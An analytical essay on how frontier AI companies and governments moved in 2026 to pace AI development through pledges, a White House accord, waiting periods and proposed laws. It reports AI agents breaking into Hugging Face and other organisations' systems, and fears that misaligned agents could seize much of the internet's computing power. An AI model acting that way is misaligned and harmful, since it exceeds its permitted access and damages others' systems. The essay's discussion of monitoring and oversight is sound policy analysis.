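In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, it rewrote that policy so that it would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

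OpenAI has had a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Both clauses make a company's restraint depend on what others do, as Alder's and Birch's did. But OpenAI and Anthropic had no agreement with their rivals, so a rival would forfeit nothing by racing. Anthropic also rarely meets its own condition, judging by Amodei's statement that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The more useful part of OpenAI's clause is the requirement to announce any adjustment, since outsiders would at least learn that the standard had changed.

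### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that models could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. They also wrote that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

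The signatories give different reasons in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, wants the United States to support the effort for the sake of the free world's liberties and everyone's prosperity. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped to establish common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate. Such common knowledge is very important in an assurance problem.

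Dean Ball, another signatory, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's (quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Ball and Gao seem unlikely to agree on a speed limit.

The signatories could agree on the statement because it doesn't specify when to slow down. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. Somebody who wants to stop the race and somebody who wants a brief delay can both want these tools, and they can argue later about when to use them. This is a fairly impressive incompletely theorized agreement, given that the signatories' employers compete with one another. But they signed as individuals, and the statement doesn't commit any company.

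### Amodei's September essay

By September, OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training after security incidents of its own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

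On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as the ones in that attack, could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

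He wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. This resembles a casuist's use of a paradigm case, because he was asking companies to accept a rival's failure as a settled example and judge their own systems against it. To support this request, he pointed to similar but less severe incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. When people called for a pause in 2023, he could not see what researchers would do with the extra time, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from the newer models, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

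His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while allowing for the risk of secret cheating.

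Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei favoured checkpoints for the second, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. A developer whose model reached a certain level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before taking it further.

Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, said in a comment on the July statement that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already publicly supported having the ability to slow down. Supporting that ability also falls short of promising to slow down.

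Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October, when it agreed to an assessment by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff. thezvi thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. Still, in November METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, an uncomfortable finding that a less independent evaluator might have withheld.

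### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented it as a sign that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

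The accord has four layers of control. The signatories agreed on dates for these layers at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters and published by CNA.

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Announce a process for them by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
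| An internal team to monitor model safety | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An external auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The dates are an improvement, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. The content of the standards is much less clear. The controls should monitor alignment in critical areas and prevent models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened at Hugging Face. That incident gives the six companies at least one shared case to work from. But the White House statement, as Reuters reported it, doesn't specify how good the controls must be or what a company must do if they fail.

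None of these measures requires a company to slow down. A developer could hire an auditor, hold its board meeting and still release a new model every month without breaking the accord.

### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

On 30 November Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text and other data. The company wanted time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

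Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical employees had moved to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others would follow.

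Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given how close together the American developers are. He also thinks American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. METR's estimate makes the delay look smaller. If Anthropic now makes a year's worth of its earlier progress in 26 weeks, a complete six-week halt would stretch that to 32 weeks. That would still be much faster than the year before, and Anthropic delayed only the training of one model.

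Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent that day, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WPXI. One day's trading doesn't show why people bought the shares, but it gives no support to the fear that a company's share price would fall if it waited.

Amodei also announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Under that wording, the company can still use the model for safety research immediately. Amodei called the wait an experiment and a small first step. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

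Häggström, a critic of AI development, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver ought to stop instead. After reading the second essay, he thought he should have said the car slowed only to 85. He imagined that a self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law would total 360 to 540 days.

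Even these totals overstate the delay, because the company can keep using its previous model while it waits. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one would triple it. During a 14-day wait, the researchers do 28 days of unassisted work instead of 42. Once they have the new model, they make up the missing 14 days of work in less than five days. With these invented numbers, six waits would delay research by about four weeks, and the proposed legal waits would delay it by about four to six months.

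Whatever the total, the wait also gives people time to study a model before it helps design its successor, and it prevents each model from starting on the next one immediately. Anthropic could help outsiders judge whether 14 days is long enough by publishing what it learned during the first wait.

Anthropic says the law should require a wait of at least 60 days, and that it would accept this if its rivals were bound too. Without any assurance about them, it will wait only 14 days. A company in Alder's position could sincerely prefer that everyone hold back and still refuse to do so alone, so the difference doesn't prove that Anthropic is asking others to make a sacrifice it won't make itself.

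### OpenAI's limits on capability

On the same day, OpenAI published a shorter statement by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes two principles. First, there should be limits on how capable "superintelligence" becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Second, developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

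The first principle goes further than Amodei's plan because it would apply even to perfectly aligned AI. Altman and Brockman think that AI far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Amodei wants to slow progress until safety work catches up, but he does not propose a limit on how far AI should eventually advance.

The second principle is very close to one of Amodei's. He wants the law to allow blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safety and security. OpenAI argues mainly about who controls the future, and Anthropic about keeping safety work level with progress, but both arrive at thresholds that a developer may not pass without safeguards. This is the best example so far of rival developers reaching the same rule for different reasons.

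The developers don't agree about who should enforce a pause or slowdown. Altman and Brockman's statement never mentions government, legislation or regulators. They want developers to work together on common standards, and they write that "society must answer" how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't explain how. In an accompanying post, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman likewise wrote that society would have to decide and that the details would matter a lot. The statement includes nothing that would stop a developer that refused to join. Its failure to mention legislation doesn't prove that OpenAI opposes it, since the company has proposed government action elsewhere.

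The statement does suggest a way to measure capability. OpenAI proposes to base the thresholds on perplexity, used with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … , p_N to the N words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gave the next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, and OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

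A shared number would address part of the problem Rawls saw in agreements without common rules of evidence, because companies would have less room to argue about whether a model was "dangerous". They would still have to test their models on the same text, which none of the models had seen in training, and adjust for differences in how the models divide text into pieces. Perplexity is also a poor guide to what a model will do with its abilities. Two models could predict text equally well even if only one had learned, in later training, to break into computers.

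For the first threshold, OpenAI would require developers to show that people can still monitor the model. It hasn't proposed a number for that threshold or a pass mark for monitoring, so no company could break the rule yet. But it has begun to publish its own perplexity figures, which is a real concession because competitors would find them useful.

### What each company gave up

Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". They complained that they were making such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed similar standards. The table compares the signatories' reasons and promises with what they did.

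| | Stated reason | What it promised | Cost it bore | Later conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Safety work must keep up with capability | Embedded evaluators, the accord, a 14-day wait | At least six weeks on its next model, and a pause in new releases | Let METR in; released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November before disclosing the pause |
| OpenAI | People must stay in control, and developers need shared standards | Embedded evaluators, the accord | The September pause, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November; began publishing perplexity figures |
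| Google | Hassabis supported the ability to slow down | The accord | No comparable pause publicly known | Released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November |
| Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX | No joint reason, though Musk endorsed Amodei's essay | The accord | Unclear | Agreed to the accord's dates with the other signatories |

The count of Google's releases comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay. The account also quotes Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, who said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. If he was right, Google saw much the same development as Anthropic and responded by releasing models, while Anthropic held some back.

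Google didn't break a promise by releasing its model, because it had never promised to hold its models back. OpenAI didn't break one either when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. But the releases show why a company might hesitate to delay its own model when others don't delay theirs.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in the summer after their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems, which gave both companies good reasons to stop whether or not they had promised to. Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because Amodei says no incident caused it. Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its unconditional promise to pause, so a written pledge was evidently not necessary for a delay. Keeping the pledge might still have made it harder to end the delay too soon.

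Outsiders can't yet tell what will end this delay. Anthropic has said it must be satisfied with its progress, but it hasn't published the standard it will apply. If it starts pretraining in January, METR's evaluators may be able to say whether the weights are better protected than they were in November. The delay would be easier to treat as a precedent if Anthropic stated which problems would have been serious enough to extend it.

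### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its interests instead of the public's. On this view, Anthropic describes AI as dangerous so that the government will impose rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't.

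Others have since made similar charges. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said after the November essay that only firms with large legal teams could cope with such rules. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share sale only days before its June call for developers to slow down.

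Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their fears. He saw a real philosophical divide between Sacks, who expected gradual improvement in a competitive market, and Clark, who thought AI might learn to improve itself and that developers didn't fully understand the systems they were growing. Albergotti is probably right that the two were sincere, since Amodei was working on AI risks years before he had a company to protect. But a sincere person can still propose a rule that happens to help his business, so judging the charge requires examining the rules themselves.

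Several of Amodei's proposals would be odd choices for a company that wanted protection. He thinks states should be free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and that a company that obeys the new rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. An industry trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for one weak national law and immunity from lawsuits. The waiting period would also be hardest on the companies that rely most on their own models for research, including Anthropic.

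Other proposals would help Anthropic. Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, and take stronger measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. There may be good security reasons for all of this, but it would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. A young company hoping to build a frontier model would also have to pay for audits and evaluators before it had many customers.

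The charge is therefore somewhat convincing against particular proposals but not very convincing against the plan as a whole. Sacks's opponents could also point out that companies influence the government when they ask for weaker rules. PPC Land reports that a draft order in May 2026 gave the government 90 days to review powerful models before release, and that Trump delayed signing it after objections from the industry and from Sacks, who had by then left his White House post. The order Trump eventually signed gave the government 30 days.

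### Making the pledges law

In the November essay Amodei welcomed the White House accord but argued that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public in danger. His five principles for legislation would turn most of Anthropic's own promises into duties for every frontier developer:

1. Developers assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of selling them.
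2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models.
3. Evaluators work inside each company.
4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones, and a qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. The government can block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without better safeguards.

A law would address OpenAI's complaint that it doesn't know what standards its rivals follow. It would also make caution less of a competitive disadvantage, because a company that waited would know its American competitors were waiting too. Amodei still rejects a full stop to development as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely.

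A promise written into law can still be hard to enforce. thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that anyone can specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy. Le Pogam focuses on government instead, objecting that Amodei wants to align AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

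President Trump's objection is about China. When he called off the signing of the May order, he said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", as Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei answers that stricter export controls would preserve the American lead and give companies room to be careful. If each wait delayed an American developer by its full 90 days, four generations of models would use up a 12-month lead. If the developer kept working with its previous model, as in the earlier example, each wait would delay it by about 30 days, and the same lead would last for about 12 generations. Both figures assume that Chinese developers don't slow down.

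Some members of Congress think the plan is much too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes a position between theirs and Amodei's on how to begin. The AI Futures Project had earlier proposed an international effort followed by serious domestic regulation, but now suggests it may be better to start domestically.

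Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for a bill. They may still face a hostile White House. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". People who want a ban could therefore support his bill as a first step. Casar and Amodei could both support blocking a particular model that had passed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Once its developer had built the safeguards, Amodei would let the company continue, but Casar would not if he considered the model superintelligent.
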